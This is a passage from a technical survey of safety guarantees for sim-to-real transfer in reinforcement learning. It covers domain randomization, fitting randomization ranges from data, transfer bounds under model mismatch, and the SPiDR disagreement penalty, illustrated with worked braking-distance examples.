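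maximize over φ the sum over the log of log E_{ξ ~ μ_φ}[ p_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

Here p_ξ is the probability of the next state in the simulator with parameters ξ. The policy then trains on the fitted distribution.

Their main result is that the estimate is consistent. As N grows, the mean approaches the true parameters ξ* and the covariance shrinks to zero, so the fitted distribution collapses onto the real system. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

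- **The real system is in the class.** Some setting ξ* reproduces the real transition probabilities.
- **Regularity.** The probability density of the next state is bounded and changes continuously with ξ, and the search for φ stays within known bounds.
- **Positivity.** Every candidate distribution gives every logged transition at least some fixed positive density. Ordinary Gaussian noise violates this, because its density falls towards zero far from the mean, but they show that a weaker condition on the tails is enough.
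- **Identifiability.** On the states and actions in the log, only the distribution concentrated at ξ* reproduces the real transition probabilities.

These give weak consistency, meaning that the probability of a large error goes to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a bounded rate as φ changes, the estimate is strongly consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth with probability one. The extra condition holds when the next-state densities vary smoothly with mass, friction and similar quantities. Systems with hard contacts can still satisfy it, because contacts make the dynamics jump as the state changes rather than as the parameters change.

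The proof uses the fact that, with unlimited data, the average log-likelihood equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real next-state distribution and the fitted one. The average is therefore highest when the two distributions agree, which by identifiability happens only at ξ*. The rest of the proof shows that the average over a large finite log is close to this limit for all φ at once, so the best φ for the log must be close to the best φ overall.

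Identifiability is the assumption most likely to fail. A log of gentle driving, for example, may contain almost no information about hard braking. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in this case the estimate converges to a set of distributions that all explain the log equally well, but they cannot say in general how large the set is. The policy may then train on any distribution in the set, including one that is wrong about emergency stops.

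The fitted distribution is also not a posterior, although both are distributions over ξ learned from data. After a single logged transition, the likelihood is highest for a distribution that puts all its weight on the ξ that best explains it, while a posterior would still be wide. The maximum-likelihood covariance describes how much variation in ξ helps to explain the log, not how much uncertainty about ξ remains, so a narrow fit does not support a claim that the cost stays within budget with probability 1 − δ. Consistency concerns the limit of unlimited data and does not determine how many transitions are enough.

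### How quickly the data help

For linear systems there are rates. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study linear dynamics with quadratic costs, the setting of the earlier result by Nguyen-Le and Matni. An engineer runs N experiments, estimates the system's matrices by least squares and computes a confidence region, an ellipsoid that contains the true matrices with high probability. They compare three ways to design the controller:

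| Method | What it optimizes | Leading term of the excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Cost on the estimated system, treated as exact | tr(HF⁻¹)/N |
| Domain randomization | Average cost, uniform over the confidence region | tr(HF⁻¹)/N |
| Robust control | Worst shortfall over the confidence region | k·‖HF⁻¹‖/N |

The excess cost is the cost beyond what the best controller for the true system would incur, and the table omits constant factors. F measures how informative the experiments are, H measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in each parameter, and k is the number of parameters. The trace tr sums the contributions of all the parameters, while the robust bound multiplies the largest contribution by k, so the robust bound can be up to k times larger. No method can improve on the first rate by more than a constant factor, so a fitted randomization range adds little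 excess cost in the long run.

This holds only if the range shrinks as data is added. Their bound for domain randomization contains a term proportional to the variance of the training distribution, and the confidence region works because its variance falls as 1/N. If the range stayed fixed and wide, some loss would remain however much data was collected.

With little data, a controller designed without accounting for uncertainty can fail to stabilize the real system. In a one-dimensional example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control. An engineer who estimates 1.01 and treats it as exact (certainty equivalence) computes a controller that subtracts 0.0424 times the state, so the real state still grows by about 0.8% per step, without limit. Robust control over any interval between 0.3 and 1.8 that contains the true value stabilizes the system. In simulations of a system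 with three state variables, robust control and domain randomization both achieved stability after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did, and domain randomization later improved faster than robust control.

Fujinami and colleagues could prove the low-data advantage only for robust control. For domain randomization, they could not rule out a controller that does well on most of a wide distribution but very badly near the true system. The averaged constraint has the same weakness, and fitting the distribution to data reduces it only once the data have narrowed the distribution. Their analysis also assumes that the real system is linear and that the confidence region can contain it. They leave open the case where the model class is wrong.

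### A policy that keeps estimating

Fitting can continue after deployment. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a network, the encoder, that compresses recent transitions into a short vector z describing the current system. The policy receives z as an input and can drive differently on different floors. After N real transitions, the estimate differs from its eventual value z* by an average of e(N), which goes to zero as N grows. Their bound on the real cost is

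C(π, p*) ≤ d + L · e(N)

where L limits how much the expected cost can change per unit of change in z.

The derivation assumes that the policy is safe in every training environment when it has the right z, and that the real system belongs to the training distribution. With z*, the real cost is therefore at most d, and an error in z adds at most L times its size. Han and Feng state the smoothness assumption for changes in the environment, but the bound requires smoothness for errors in the policy's input. A policy that switches abruptly from gentle to hard driving at some value of z could satisfy the first condition but not the second.

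The deployed policy starts out cautious to cover the extra term L·e(N). It judges each action by the upper part of the predicted cost distribution instead of the mean, and relaxes as N grows. The amount of caution depends on L, e(N) and how much the caution reduces cost, all of which come from simulation. In practice, Han and Feng use medians across simulated environments, so the estimation error exceeds the value they plan for in about half of those environments.

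The experiments are encouraging, although they too took place in simulation. In a navigation task with a cost budget of 10, the method averaged a cost of 8.9 in test environments that differed from the training ones, while plain domain randomization averaged 35.9. The method also earned less reward, 50 against 83. Without the cautious start, its average cost was 10.1, so most of the improvement came from estimating z. In a driving task, brake strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 times its default value in training and from 0.2 to 0.5 in testing. This violated the assumption that the real system belongs to the training distribution, but the average cost was 16.8, still within the budget of 20. Because the theorem doesn't apply without that assumption, the result supports the method more than the theorem.

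### A car with a brake delay

All these guarantees assume that some setting of ξ describes the real system. Suppose a real car has good tyres on a good floor, with f = 0.6, but its brakes respond 0.3 s after the command. The simulator has no delay, and its randomization range for friction is 0.4 to 0.8. From a speed v the real car needs

0.3v + v²/(2 × 0.6 × 9.81) metres

to stop. The engineer tests it at 10 m/s and measures 11.49 m. The simulator reproduces this distance with f = 0.443, well inside the range, so nothing looks wrong. The fitted model is exact at the test speed and wrong at others:

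| Speed | Fitted model, f = 0.443 | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.87 m | 3.62 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.49 m | 11.49 m |
| 15 m/s | 25.9 m | 23.6 m |

The part of the stopping distance that depends on friction grows with the square of the speed, while the part caused by the delay grows only in proportion to the speed. Because the fit attributes the delay's effect to friction, it overestimates the stopping distance above 10 m/s and underestimates it below.

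More tests at 10 m/s make the engineer more confident in a wrong prediction of the stopping distance at 5 m/s. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.5 m, four tests give a 95% interval of about 2.75 to 3.00 m for that distance. A hundred tests narrow the interval to between 2.85 and 2.90 m, but the true distance is 3.62 m.

Suppose the car now works in a narrow aisle where it must stop within 3 m. With a hundred tests, the 95% constraint permits 5.09 m/s, and the real car needs 3.73 m to stop from that speed. The stopping distance is 4.63 m under the averaged constraint over the original range and 3.46 m under the worst-case constraint over that range, so the car exceeds the limit under all three. For this car, using the data is safer than plain domain randomization but less safe than planning for the slipperiest floor.

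Fickinger and colleagues show that if no simulator matches the real system, the estimate from offline randomization converges to whichever distribution comes closest on the logged states and actions. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted next-state probabilities. They also show that, over H steps, the expected total of any quantity between 0 and 1 at each step differs by at most H²Δ between the two systems. They apply this bound to reward, but it also holds for cost. With 100 steps, the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.01. For the delayed car Δ is 1, because just after the brake command the simulated car slows down and the real one doesn't.

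The latent-embedding bound's failure is harder to detect. An encoder trained on the simulator without a delay, and given only stops from 10 m/s, could converge to the z for a floor with f = 0.443. Its estimation error then goes to zero, because z* is defined as the value the encoder converges to. The bound therefore approaches d, while the real cost in the aisle stays above d.

### Other data, richer simulators and wider posteriors

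A defender of fitting can fairly reply that the engineer tested at the wrong speed. The data should come from the states the policy will visit, and a few stops from 5 m/s would have exposed the problem, because only f = 0.352 explains them. Adding these stops to the dataset is not enough, though, because a least-squares fit to equal numbers of tests at both speeds gives f = 0.437, which still predicts 2.92 m at 5 m/s. The longer stops have more influence on the fit. Bayes' rule only compares values of ξ with one another, so it does not show when all of them fit badly. The engineer has to compare the fitted model's predictions with the measurements at each speed.

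Collecting data from the states the policy will visit is also circular, because those states depend on training, which depends on the data. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025), on robots that handle flexible objects such as cables, starts with a policy trained on the prior. The robot runs this policy once. The method infers a posterior from that run over several rounds of simulation, then trains a second policy on the posterior. The data then come from a policy built for the task, but the robot has to run that policy before any fitting has made it safer.

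The same method adapts the range of ξ during inference instead of keeping it fixed. This would be necessary for the delayed car if the engineer tested it only at 5 m/s, because the best value of f, 0.352, lies outside the range. With fixed limits, the posterior would concentrate at f = 0.4 and predict 3.19 m.

Adding the delay to the simulator as a second parameter deals with the cause. Stops from 5 and 10 m/s together then determine both unknowns, and the fit gives f = 0.6 and a delay of 0.3 s. If the engineer tests only at 10 m/s, a continuous range of combinations fits, from f = 0.443 with no delay to f = 0.8 with a delay of 0.51 s. The predicted stopping distance from 5 m/s then ranges from 2.87 to 4.15 m. This posterior is much wider than the earlier one, and it contains the true values. A constraint with a small enough δ would make the car drive more slowly until someone tested it at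 another speed.

This works because the engineer thought of the delay. But as Muratore and colleagues point out, a simulator remains an approximation even with very accurate parameters. The engineer can widen the posterior as a precaution, for example by counting a hundred tests as five, but can't tell from the tests at 10 m/s how much widening the 5 m/s stop requires. The posterior would have to reach f = 0.352 to cover that stop with friction alone, and a policy that planned for that value would allow 14.5 m for a stop from 10 m/s that takes 11.49 m.

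Choosing the distribution by results on the real system, as Vuong and colleagues propose, does not require a correct model. For the 10 m limit, a search on the real car would find that training with f = 0.434 gives 9.23 m/s, the highest safe speed, even though the floor's friction is 0.6. That value of f is specific to the task, so the 3 m limit would require a new search, with more stops by the real car, which would find f = 0.334.

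## When the real system lies outside the range

The main dispute about domain randomization concerns real systems that fall outside the training range. Aljalbout and colleagues write that randomization can reduce all kinds of reality gap, while *Physical AI* states that neither narrow nor broad distributions cover contact or execution effects that the simulator leaves out. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a system can be outside the range in two ways. A parameter such as friction can have a value outside its interval, which a wider interval would have included. The simulator can also leave out an effect, and this structural mismatch is harder to deal with because no parameter setting reproduces the effect.

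### A friction value below the interval

The vehicle that must stop within 10 m was trained on simulated floors with friction f between 0.4 and 0.8. If the real floor has f = 0.3, the highest safe speed is 7.67 m/s.

| Constraint in training | Permitted speed | Lowest friction at which it stops in 10 m | Stopping distance at f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over μ | 10.64 m/s | 0.577 | 19.2 m |
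| CVaR, worst tenth | 9.07 m/s | 0.420 | 14.0 m |
| Worst case over the range | 8.86 m/s | 0.400 | 13.3 m |

Caution inside the range reduces the excess from 9.2 m to 3.3 m. Fitting the distribution to test stops does no better if the range stays fixed, because the posterior concentrates at f = 0.4 and permits a speed of 8.86 m/s. A policy with memory would detect unusually weak braking, but its training included none that weak, and the theorems about memory do not cover its response.

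Widening the range to include the real floor ensures a safe speed only under the worst-case constraint. If μ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.8, the averaged constraint permits 10.0 m/s, and the vehicle still needs 17.0 m to stop at f = 0.3. The worst-case constraint limits the speed to 7.67 m/s, which is safe.

A Wasserstein ball can also recover that speed if the engineer measures distance in 1/f, to which stopping distance is proportional. Distance in f, used earlier, doesn't work without a lower limit on friction. With distance in 1/f, a ball of radius r raises the worst-case average of 1/f by exactly r. The average over μ is 1.733, and 1/f on the real floor is 3.333, so a radius of 1.60 covers the difference and permits 7.67 m/s. A radius of 1.0 would permit 8.47 m/s, and the vehicle would then need 12.2 m to stop on the real floor. To choose a large enough radius, the engineer must already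 know roughly how slippery the floor might be.

In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) used a simulated pendulum to compare a training range that misses the target system with one that contains it. The target had a mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess for both was 1.0. The widest range around that guess reached a mass of only 1.5. Policies trained on it scored −764 on the target (higher is better), and policies trained on a range of 0.3 to 3.0, which contains the target, scored −749, a difference within the noise. Policies trained on values estimated from 50 measured runs scored −337.

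Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a single policy for the whole plausible range is mediocre on any particular system, though they say the wide range may also have needed longer training. When they moved the target further from the initial guess, widening the range did help policies trained without measurements. They scored policies by return, with no safety constraint, so the experiment shows that coverage can fail to improve performance but does not test its effect on safety. They also deliberately excluded structural mismatch, and they expect wide randomization to be more useful where it is present.

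### Effects that no parameter reproduces

The car from the previous section has brakes that respond 0.3 s late and drives on a floor with f = 0.6. If the simulator has no delay, the mismatch is structural, and the value of f that gives the correct stopping distance changes with speed. That value is 0.443 at 10 m/s, 0.352 at 5 m/s, and 0.13 at 1 m/s, where the real car needs 0.385 m to stop. It goes to zero as the speed does, so every simulator in a range with a positive lower limit on f underestimates the stopping distance at some low speeds.

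The engineer could lower the limit to 0.13 and plan for the worst case, which would cover all speeds from 1 m/s upwards. But to stay within the 10 m limit, the car could drive at only 5.1 m/s, although 9.23 m/s is safe. A wide enough range can sometimes account for an effect that it cannot reproduce, but the policy performs worse in conditions where the substitute is far too pessimistic.

This also explains how ranges estimated from real data can compensate for unmodelled effects, as Aljalbout and colleagues report. The compensation holds under the conditions that produced the data. *World Models* (2026) notes that randomization varies parameters within a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions, such as perfectly rigid bodies in contact, may not match reality.

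*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* formalizes this using the robot's equation of motion, which balances inertia, gravity, contact forces and other terms against the torques at the joints. Changing a simulator parameter changes some of these terms, which is equivalent to adding a torque that depends on the robot's state to the original simulator. A randomization range therefore corresponds to a family of extra-torque functions, one for each parameter setting ξ. The real robot also differs from the original simulator by some extra-torque function, and the range covers the robot only if that function belongs to the family. It often doesn't, because the simulator may not let the user vary a parameter such as the softness of contacts, or because its motor model is too simple to produce effects such as torque that varies with joint position.

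A coverage guarantee would require the real function to be in the family, but a policy can succeed without such a guarantee. The paper says that successful transfer itself requires the real function to be in the family, which is too strong, since its own policies trained with plain randomization walked on the real robot in the laboratory.

The paper tested both ways of being outside the range. Widening every range by 10% beyond the training limits lowered the success rate of plain randomization from 94.1% to 89.5%. With joint springs, which the training simulator did not model, two of the three trained policies collapsed and the third stood still. The springs were stiff and the widening was mild, so the comparison does not prove that structural mismatch is always worse. The real robot also fell with every policy trained by plain randomization when walking on a soft gym mat.

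To address this, the paper draws the extra torque from randomly generated neural networks, which can represent many more functions. With the springs, policies trained this way walked at 0.36 m/s when the commanded speed was 0.8 m/s. This larger family is still limited, for example to 50 newton-metres at each joint.

### A bound on the real cost

A system outside the range can still have a provable guarantee if it is close enough to the simulators. The bound by As and colleagues mentioned earlier covers both kinds of outside system. The proof for one simulator with transition probabilities p_ξ is as follows.

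1. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards when the policy π runs on the real system.
2. Imagine runs whose first k transitions come from the simulator and whose later transitions come from the real system. With k = 0 the expected cost is the real cost C(π, p*). As k grows, it approaches the simulated cost C(π, ξ).
3. Compare the runs for k and k + 1. They agree until the simulator has made k transitions and reached some state s, where the policy takes action a. The next state s′ then comes from p* in one case and from p_ξ in the other, and the real system takes over in both. The expected costs therefore differ by γ^(k+1) times the difference between the average of V(s′) under p* and under p_ξ.
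4. Add up these differences for all k. The intermediate costs cancel, which is why the result is called the telescoping lemma:

C(π, p*) = C(π, ξ) + γ/(1 − γ) · E_{(s,a)~d_ξ}[ E_{p*}[V(s′)] − E_{p_ξ}[V(s′)] ]

Here d_ξ is the distribution of states and actions that π visits in the simulator, with later steps counting for less.

5. Suppose V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. In the picture of reshaping a sand pile, moving a grain by a distance x then changes V at that grain by at most Lx. The difference in the brackets is therefore at most L times the Wasserstein distance W(p_ξ, p*). This is one direction of a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein.
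6. Average over draws of ξ from μ:

C(π, p*) ≤ E_μ[C(π, ξ)] + γL/(1 − γ) · E_μ[ E_{(s,a)~d_ξ}[ W(p_ξ, p*)(s, a) ] ]

The averaged constraint controls the first term on the right. The second term allows for the sim-to-real gap and has three factors: the typical error in a single predicted step, the sensitivity L of future cost to such an error, and a factor for the length of the run.

Braking shows how the three factors combine. The vehicle moving at 8.86 m/s stops in 10 m in a simulator with f = 0.4, but the real floor has f = 0.3. There is no discounting, so the number of steps replaces γ/(1 − γ). The simulated stop takes 2.26 s, or 226 steps of 0.01 s. In each step the simulator removes 0.0098 m/s more speed than the real floor would. On the real floor, an extra 1 m/s adds at most 3.01 m to the stopping distance. Multiplying the three numbers gives 6.7 m, and adding this to the simulated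 10 m gives a bound of 16.7 m. The true distance is 13.3 m, which the telescoping lemma alone gives exactly. The bound is looser because it uses the sensitivity at full speed for the whole stop, although the real sensitivity falls to zero as the vehicle slows.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* claims that randomization can help when the real system is near the training variations. The bound defines "near" for a safety budget as a small product of the three factors. The error counts only in states that the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can reduce the allowance by avoiding states where the simulators are inaccurate. The penalty method in the next section builds on this.

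Measuring the error as a Wasserstein distance matters for the car with late brakes. The total variation distance between its next state and the simulated one reaches 1, as in the previous section, but the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.04 m/s per hundredth of a second.

The bound assumes that V changes smoothly. If a robot walks beside a drop, a shift of one centimetre can change its future cost from zero to the maximum, which makes L so large that the bound is useless.

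### Why the length of the run matters

The factor γ/(1 − γ) rises from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 999 at γ = 0.999. L can also grow with the horizon, because one bad transition may lead to a state that incurs cost at every later step. In that case the allowance grows with the square of the horizon.

The same square appears in the simulation lemma, an older result about total variation distance. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and the next-state probabilities in the two systems differ by at most δ in total variation. The costs of any policy in the two systems then differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts too much. It treats the error at each step as if it always affected fresh probability, and after enough steps it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two distributions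 still overlap, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − δ per step, and obtain

|C(π, p*) − C(π, ξ)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

At γ = 0.99, the largest possible cost is 100.

| Error per step, δ | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

For small errors the improvement is slight, and Lobel and Parr prove that the classic bound is the best possible linear approximation there. They also construct two systems that reach their own bound, which proves that nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In their example, rewritten for costs, a machine stays in a safe state forever in the simulator, but on the real system it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that costs 1 at every step from then on. The simulated cost is zero and the real cost is 49.7, so an error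 of 1% per step can produce about half of the largest possible cost.

### What only the real system can supply

Estimating L and W requires data from the real system. In the braking example, an engineer who estimated L in simulation, at 8.86 m/s and f = 0.4, would find that an extra 1 m/s adds at most 2.26 m to the stopping distance. The correct figure for the real floor is 3.01 m, so the engineer's allowance would be a quarter too small even if W were known exactly.

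Exchanging the two systems in the telescoping lemma removes the real L from the bound. The bound then uses the sensitivity of the simulated cost, which an engineer can measure in simulation, but it averages W over the states that the policy visits on the real system. In the example, the simulated stop lasts 2.26 s and the real one 3.01 s, so the unknown is now the length of the real run instead of the sensitivity. An engineer who knows a limit on W that holds in every state needs neither quantity.

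That limit still depends on the real system. A real machine with late brakes and one without are equally consistent with everything the simulator can produce, but W differs between them. As and colleagues assume a bounded gap in their problem setting. In support, they note that policies trained in current simulators have already transferred to several kinds of robot without further training. This makes a finite gap plausible, which is all their assumption requires, but we would need to know the gap's size to calculate a budget.

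### Simulators that are all close and all wrong

As and colleagues also give a small example in which domain randomization produces an unsafe policy even though every simulator is close to reality. The example has three states, at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The agent starts in state 0, where the reward and cost are both 0, and takes one of two actions. It then moves to state 1 or state 2 and stays there. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 gives neither.

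For γ = 0.9 and a distance of ε = 0.1, the budget is d = 5.4. Reaching state 1 adds γ/(1 − γ) = 9 to both the reward and the cost, so each cost is 9 times the probability of reaching that state.

| Action | Chance of state 1, simulators | Simulated cost | Chance of state 1, real system | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The real system differs from the simulators by moving 0.1 of probability between neighbouring states, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1. Training selects the first action because, in simulation, it earns more reward than the second and exactly meets the budget. On the real system, the first action has a cost of 6.3, which is over the budget, whereas the second would have been safe.

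The transfer bound gives exactly this figure. Future cost is 10 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, so L = 10 and γL/(1 − γ) = 90. The error occurs only in the starting state, which has weight 1 − γ = 0.1 among the visited states, so the average distance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The allowance is therefore 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the bound is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3.

No training distribution over these simulators helps, because they all have the same transition probabilities. For the same reason, CVaR, the worst case over the range, and any posterior all give a cost of 5.4 for the first action. Memory doesn't help either, since only one choice matters.

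A defender of randomization may object that nobody would train on identical simulators. This objection succeeds if the engineer widens the range far enough and also replaces the averaged constraint with a worst-case one. Suppose the chance of reaching state 1 varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 for the first action and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, so that the real system is inside the range. The averaged constraint still selects the first action, because its average cost is 5.4. The worst-case constraint selects the second, because the first action's cost can reach 6.3.

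The violation in this example is 9ε. With ε = 0.01, the budget is 4.59 and the real cost is 4.68, an excess of only 2%. The example shows that no guarantee can hold for all nearby systems without a margin, but small errors lead to large violations only when L or the horizon is large relative to the budget.

### Training with a smaller budget

If the engineer does know a limit on the allowance, they can subtract it from the budget d before training, and the transfer bound then keeps the real cost within d. In the three-state example, the reduced budget is 5.4 − 0.9 = 4.5. The first action now exceeds the budget, so training selects the second, whose real cost is exactly 5.4.

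That calculation relies on knowing that the simulators are wrong only in the starting state. An engineer who knows only that the distance is at most 0.1 in every state must allow for 90 × 0.1 = 9, which exceeds the whole budget, so no policy qualifies.

For the vehicle on the floor with f = 0.3, the right reduced budget is an average stopping distance of 5.2 m over μ. This permits a speed of 7.67 m/s, and the remaining 4.8 m covers the difference between the average floor and the real one. If the real floor has f = 0.6 instead, the vehicle drives nearly 30% slower than it needs to.

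Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, express the same condition as a comparison between two quantities. The simulation margin is the real cost limit minus the limit used in simulation. The sim-to-real gap is

ε(π) = c_max/(1 − γ) · ( ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1 − γ) )

where c_max is the largest cost of one step, ε₀ is the total variation distance between the real and simulated starting states, and ε_T is the average distance between the next-state distributions along the policy's simulated runs. If the margin is at least as large as the gap, the policy is safe on the real system.

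The gap grows with the square of the horizon, so even small errors can require a much stricter limit in simulation. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, identical starting states and an average error of 0.001 per step, the gap is 9.9. A real limit of 10 then requires a simulated limit of 0.1. At an error of 0.002, no simulated limit is low enough. Tangri and Calliess base their safety guarantee on real data rather than on the gap.

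Real data can also supply the missing limit on the error. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate an upper bound on the difference between a simple model's predicted next state and the average next state of a more realistic system. They choose sample points that cover the state space, try every input many times at each point, and average the results. They then fit a function that is at least as large as every observed difference plus allowances for sampling error and for the states between the points. A controller that tolerates disturbances of that size should meet its specification on the realistic system with high probability. Because the bound varies with the state, the controller can be less cautious where the bound is smaller.

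This takes a lot of data. If the sampling allowances equal one standard deviation of the next state, 100 repetitions limit the chance of an error to 3% for each coordinate at a given state and input. With 1,000 sample points and ten inputs, that is a million transitions. The proof applies the probability inequality to one state and input at a time, so a guarantee for all of them together would need more repetitions. The samples must also cover states that would be dangerous to test on a real machine. Sangeerth and colleagues avoid this problem by using a high-fidelity simulator in place of the real system, so they don't measure the gap between that simulator and the physical robot.

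### When the mismatch has a known structure

Knowing where the mismatch enters the system can replace some of this data. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems with two layers. In a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the outer states are position and velocity, and the inner states are tilt and rate of rotation. Tilt affects how the drone moves, but position and velocity do not affect how it tilts.

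Their training simulator leaves out the inner layer. The policy names a tilt, and the simulated drone has that tilt at once. A real drone takes time to rotate, and no parameter of the simulator reproduces this, so the mismatch is structural and deliberate. On the full system a conventional controller turns the drone towards the tilt that the policy requests. The guarantee is

P(safe at every step up to T) ≥ 1 − δ − L·(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

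In training, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of any unsafe step in the simulator is also at most δ. The last term is the loss from transfer. The initial tracking error, e₀, is the expected difference between the requested and actual tilt at the start of the run. At each step, the error is at most a fraction α of its previous value plus β times the change in the request. D bounds the total expected change in the requests over the run, and L now bounds how much the probabilities of the next outer state change per unit of tilt error.

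The proof follows the same pattern as the transfer bound. The mismatch at each step is at most L times the current tracking error, and the mismatches add up along the run. Because old errors fade geometrically, the tracking errors sum to at most (e₀ + βD)/(1 − α) for a run of any length. The horizon factor is replaced by 1/(1 − α), which depends on how fast the inner controller works. The bound can still grow over a long run, because D increases as the drone keeps manoeuvring.

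With α = β = 0.5 and no initial error, the loss is L·D. If L·D = 0.03 and the engineer wants the drone to be safe with 95% probability, they must train the policy with δ = 0.02. Rabiei and colleagues recommend tightening the training constraint in this way. With a slower controller (α = 0.9), the loss rises to 0.15, and no training constraint can guarantee 95% safety.

The assumptions about structure are strict. When the actual tilt equals the requested one, the simulator must predict the drone's movement correctly, so the guarantee fails if the simulator has the wrong mass or leaves out wind. The tracking error must also start to shrink as soon as the request stops changing. Brakes that build up pressure gradually can meet this condition, but the car whose brakes do nothing for 0.3 s does not if its controller acts many times within that delay.

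Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a goal on the edge of its safe region. They varied the strength and damping of the inner controller and flew from 100 starting points with each setting. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also had the largest tracking errors. For the other settings, 100 flights without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. The pattern agrees with the theorem, but Rabiei and colleagues found it hard to isolate the effect of changing requests, because the policy's requests depend on how well the controller has followed the earlier ones.

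## The case for penalizing disagreement between simulators

Reducing the budget makes a policy more careful everywhere, including in states where the simulators are accurate. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a wet ramp or a dry corridor. Each route costs 3 in simulation against a budget of 5, but the real costs are 7 for the ramp and 3.2 for the corridor. To exclude the ramp, the engineer would have to cut the budget below 3, which would also exclude the corridor. Adding a penalty of 4 to the ramp and 0.2 to the corridor excludes only the ramp.

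At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, As and colleagues presented SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), a method for setting such penalties. It trains on randomized simulators in the usual way but adds a disagreement penalty, an extra cost at each step where the simulators predict different next states.

The main argument from As and colleagues is practical. On their project page, they say they wanted a safe method that roboticists could adopt "without reinventing the wheel". Robust methods usually need an adversary or a new learning rule, whereas SPiDR changes one number in the recorded data. They also argue that disagreement between simulators signals danger. They plot one run of a four-legged robot in which the disagreement was 0.2 or less at most of the marked moments but rose to 0.66 and 0.86 when the robot became unstable. This is only one run, but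 it makes sense that simulators with slightly different masses or motors disagree most when a robot is about to fall.

### One change to the training loop

The algorithm adds steps 3 to 5 to ordinary domain randomization.

1. Draw N simulators from μ to run the policy in. For each of them, draw n more for comparison.
2. In each of the N simulators, let the policy choose an action, and record the reward, the cost and the next state.
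3. Put the n comparison simulators in the same starting state, apply the same action, and note the next state that each one produces.
4. For each component of the state, such as a position or a joint angle, compute the variance of the n values. The sum of these variances is the disagreement D(s, a).
5. Store c + λ·D as the cost of the step instead of c, where λ is a number that the engineer chooses.
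6. Discard the n comparison states and continue the run from the next state recorded in step 2.
7. Give the recorded runs to any solver for constrained problems, with the original budget d.

With λ = 0 this is domain randomization with an averaged constraint. The penalty raises the costs and leaves the reward unchanged, so the solver needs no modification. As and colleagues used three solvers: the multiplier method described earlier, CRPO, and Sauté RL. CRPO raises the reward while the estimated cost is within budget and lowers the cost when it is not. Sauté RL adds the cost incurred so far to the state and penalizes the reward once that total exceeds the budget.

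A policy that sees only camera images can use the same penalty. The simulator knows the true positions and speeds behind each image, so As and colleagues compute the disagreement from those rather than the pixels. In their test with images, computing the disagreement raised training time from about 30 minutes to 33.

### What the theorem covers

The safety theorem concerns a different penalty from the one in the algorithm. Let b(s, a) be a penalty that satisfies

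b(s, a) ≥ γL · W(p_ξ, p*)(s, a) for every ξ in the randomization range

where W is the Wasserstein distance and L the sensitivity of future cost from the transfer bound in the previous section. If the expected total of c + b, averaged over μ, is at most d, then C(π, p*) ≤ d, because the penalties collected during a run add up to at least the allowance in that bound.

As and colleagues use a larger penalty, with γL/(1 − γ) in place of γL. Their theorem is still correct, since a larger penalty is also safe, but the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) isn't needed. It accounts for accumulation over the run, and the penalties already accumulate as they are summed. At γ = 0.99, the factor makes the penalty 100 times larger than the bound requires.

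The theorem applies to every policy that meets the penalized constraint, whether or not it earns the highest reward. A poor solver may therefore reduce reward, but it does not undermine safety as long as someone checks the penalized cost on fresh simulators. Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee belongs to the training procedure and not to the individual policy on the actual system. The theorem does cover individual policies, so this is slightly unfair, but the objection is right about the method in practice because the condition on b involves the real system and nobody can check it in simulation.

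The algorithm uses λ·D in place of b because b cannot be obtained. In the paper's abstract, As and colleagues describe SPiDR as an algorithm with provable guarantees, and on their conference poster they call disagreement "a good heuristic" for the penalty. The guarantee is for b, so the safety of the practical method depends on how well λ·D substitutes for it.

### When variance can stand in for distance

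As and colleagues prove such a link under three assumptions. They use the mixture of all the simulators, the distribution of next states obtained by drawing a simulator from μ and running it for one step.

- **Small divergence.** At every state and action, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real next-state distribution to the mixture is at most r. The same limit holds for each simulator.
- **Bounded states.** No two states are further apart than R.
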